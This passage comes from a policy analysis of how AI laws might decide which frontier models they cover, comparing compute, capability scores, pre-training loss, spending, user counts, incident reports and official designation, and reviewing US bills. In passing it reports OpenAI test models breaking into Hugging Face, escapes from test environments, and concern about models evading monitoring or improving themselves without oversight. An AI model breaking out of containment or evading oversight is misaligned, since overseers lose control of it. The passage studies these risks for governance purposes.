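But the score is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, Google and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the model was above it. If a statute relied on the index, a new statistical method like the one Epoch AI adopted in November 2026 could also move a model across the threshold even if the model hadn't changed.

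General ability is still only a proxy for any one dangerous skill. By the earlier estimate, a threshold covering the tenth of models with the most compute would catch 32 percent of the top tenth in a particular skill. On the same assumptions, a threshold based on a perfect measure of general ability, with a correlation of 0.73 to that skill, would catch about 49 percent and still miss about half of the most dangerous models.

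### Pre-training loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models and proposed using it to slow frontier AI development. Under the proposal, all developers would accept the same series of limits, set partly by loss, and each would stop at a limit until it understood its models' behaviour and could monitor it well enough to go on. A law could use loss in the same way, or for the much less strict purpose of deciding which models it covers.

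Loss falls with better data and designs as well as with more compute, so it reflects some of the progress that a compute count misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same private set of computer code. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Models would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level in more than two years at the old pace, but in about four months at the new one.

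Pachocki named four difficulties himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- companies' figures are hard to compare
- a given loss does not correspond to any test result that officials could act on
- loss leaves out progress made after pre-training
- nobody knows how low it can go

Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could cheat. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of about two in a billion. Its loss on each would be about 20, and its average loss would rise by about 0.09. Under the scaling law in the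 earlier example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then have the same loss as one trained with about 4 × 10^24.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, one is that a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Another is that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model.

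Kaplan also objects that the limit could make models more dangerous. He argues that companies barred from improving pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks in which a model earns rewards) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That claim is more credible because the company was reporting a fault in its own methods, but it does not prove that reinforcement learning adds more risk than pre-training for the same gain in capability.

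If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could change how companies train their models and so increase the hazard it was meant to control. Rainfall indexes don't have this defect, because a bad rainfall contract can leave a farmer unpaid but can't cause a drought. A compute threshold that counts reinforcement learning gives developers less reason to change their training in this way.

Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. His main concern is AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight, and the last measure comes closest to that danger. All three require a trained model, so they have the same delay as evaluations.

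### The developer's size

A law can also cover companies instead of models. Dean W. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote that any one model's features are a poor and quickly outdated guide to risk, and that much of the danger depends on how a company conducts its work as a whole, including its work with unreleased models. One trigger they suggested was spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

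Such a rule would apply whether a company improves its models through pre-training, reinforcement learning or better data. It would cover Anthropic's smaller Claude models and GPT-5 because of who made them. A company could not escape the rule by ending a training run just below 10^26 FLOP.

A spending trigger would miss a different group of models. A small company that distils a dangerous skill from a larger model, or adds one to an open-weight model, may spend very little. The trigger could also cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and never trains a model that could help anyone build a weapon. The law would have to define which spending counts, and companies would have a reason to classify their spending as something else.

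Spending totals are also slow to capture new companies. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, counts AI development spending over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The total includes affiliates' spending, so a company cannot stay below a threshold by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. One of the thresholds is $1 billion. A developer whose spending doubles every year would cross it when annual spending reached about $570 million, because the two previous years would add about $285 million and $143 million. A start-up that had just raised $1 billion but not yet spent it would be below the threshold.

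Revenue is a worse guide, because a laboratory with rich investors can train very large models before it sells anything. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, counts a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue is above $50 million. A laboratory that trains such models but has no sales would be a frontier developer in California but not under that draft.

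### The number of users

Ball has also drafted a statute with a trigger of 25 million monthly active users in the United States. Companies that host their own models already count their users, so checking this trigger would take them little extra work.

The number of users is most relevant to harms that grow with a model's reach, such as manipulation, and least relevant to mass-casualty weapons. A trigger based on it would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a law based on user numbers would not have covered them. Nobody has a full count of users for open-weight models.

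False alarms would be common, because a cheap writing assistant can have far more users than a specialised model with dangerous skills in hacking.

### Incident reports

An incident is the closest of these triggers to the loss itself, so it comes too late to prevent that loss. It is useful for catching small failures before a large one. California's law excluded the Hugging Face break-in because it required death, injury or enormous damage for most kinds of incident. The federal drafts are broader on this point. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act does not require actual harm, although it omits deception by a model, which California's law includes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a separate kind of incident, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office does not make injury a condition.

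These reports give more warning when more near misses come before a disaster. If there are five, and companies detect and report each with a probability of 30 percent, the chance of no warning is 0.7^5, or 17 percent. If there is one, the chance is 70 percent. Hacking and escapes from test environments have already produced dozens of incidents, so reports should be fairly informative about them. Reports may give no warning of a biological weapon, because the outbreak could be the first event anyone notices.

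The Institute for Security and Technology warned that it is hard to define which incidents are "critical". A wide definition could bring officials thousands of reports about trivial faults, but California found that a narrow one misses serious incidents.

### Designation by officials

When the European Commission designates a model below 10^25 FLOP, it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act:

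- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images
- benchmark results and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its tools
- its reach in the EU market, presumed high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access
- the number of registered end users

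This is the closest equivalent in AI law to an insurer's audit. Officials can combine evidence that no formula would, and they can correct an error in one case without changing the threshold for anyone else. The scientific panel partly solves the problem that developers have no reason to come forward.

The errors come from limits on officials' information and resources. Officials cannot designate a model they have never heard of, and they may be slow, or reluctant to confront a powerful company. A designation can also be wrong, and the provider may have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment. Developers also lose some certainty, because they can calculate their training compute in advance but cannot be sure what officials will decide.

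None of the three American state laws grants a similar power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official change its compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but only upwards. The official could therefore exempt harmless models that the thresholds cover, but could not bring in dangerous models that they leave out. The bill's emergency orders would also apply only to frontier models, so the Commerce Secretary could not use them against a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if it were obviously dangerous.

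### Combining two triggers

Suppose a compute threshold misses 40 percent of hazardous models and covers 20 percent of harmless ones. A second trigger, perhaps a capability score, has the same error rates but makes its errors independently. A law could apply to models that meet either condition or only to models that meet both. For the earlier example of 40 models, ten of them hazardous, the averages would be:

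| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Hazardous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 40% | 20% | 4 | 6 |
| Either trigger | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| Both triggers | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 6.4 | 1.2 |

The best rule depends on the duty. With the costs used earlier, covering models that meet either condition cuts the total cost of errors for a reporting duty from 406 units to about 171. For mandatory approval, the total happens to be 700 units under all three rules, and if approval were any more expensive, covering only models that meet both conditions would give the lowest total.

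Toh and Jain propose an "either" rule for deciding who may have access to a model. They rate the model on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of these ratings determines access. Compute can raise the capability rating but cannot lower it, so a model that does well on tests of dangerous capabilities keeps its high rating even if its training used little compute.

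The drop from 40 to 16 percent requires the two triggers to fail independently. Let φ be the correlation between their failures. If each misses a share m of hazardous models, then:

share that both triggers miss = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.4, and the same correlation between their false alarms, an "either" rule performs like this:

| Correlation between errors | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
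|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 24% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the reduction in misses. It could arise if a quarter of hazardous models came from obscure developers and every trigger missed them, while each trigger independently missed a fifth of the rest. Two triggers would then miss 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 28 percent. A third trigger would lower this only to 25.6 percent, and no number of similar triggers could bring it below 25 percent.

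Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for real models, but the way each trigger works gives some indication. Compute and research spending both follow a developer's budget, so both will tend to miss cheap models from small companies. A spending trigger is still a useful addition because it can cover a company like Anthropic, which has a very large budget but trains many of its models with less than 10^26 operations. A capability test should catch some cheap models that the other two miss, but only if evaluators test models below the compute threshold.

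Compute is therefore best combined with a trigger that works on the models compute is most likely to miss, such as distilled models and those with a lot of post-training. If the two triggers never missed the same model, together they would miss none, even if each missed 40 percent on its own. Testing a random sample of models below the compute threshold, or designating such models after an alert, comes closer to this than adding another measure of the developer's budget.

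### The bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main federal proposals of December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They and several narrower bills use different triggers:

| Proposal | Which developers or models it covers | What leads to further action |
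|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties based on revenue and AI spending | Incidents, or a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier models | Government tests before a company uses or releases a model |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | A developer's wish to release a model, which requires approval |
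| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | Evaluation under a federal programme |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | Incidents and loss of control |

The FRONTIER Act's spending tests add duties but do not widen its coverage. In the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, "large" developers have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and need an annual compliance audit. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion, must also retain an independent organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. Both tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion and kept every run below that threshold would have none of these duties.

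The Risk Evaluation Act also relies on compute. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The SAFE AI Act relies most on capability. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which would reduce the delay that weakens most evaluations. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to frontier models but gives no FLOP figure. The final text will need a way to decide which companies receive evaluators, and if it uses compute,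 the law will overlook models below the threshold, as the others do.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent organisations doing the verification. Because the trigger is release, a company could still use a dangerous model internally without outside approval.

Two other bills address narrower problems. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to report incidents and preserve the records, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems are doing AI research themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. That is close to one of the measures Kaplan wants, and the data could help officials choose a better trigger later.

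Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. Over those 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability would drop to about a fifth of its starting level if it falls threefold a year, or to about a thirtieth if it falls tenfold a year.
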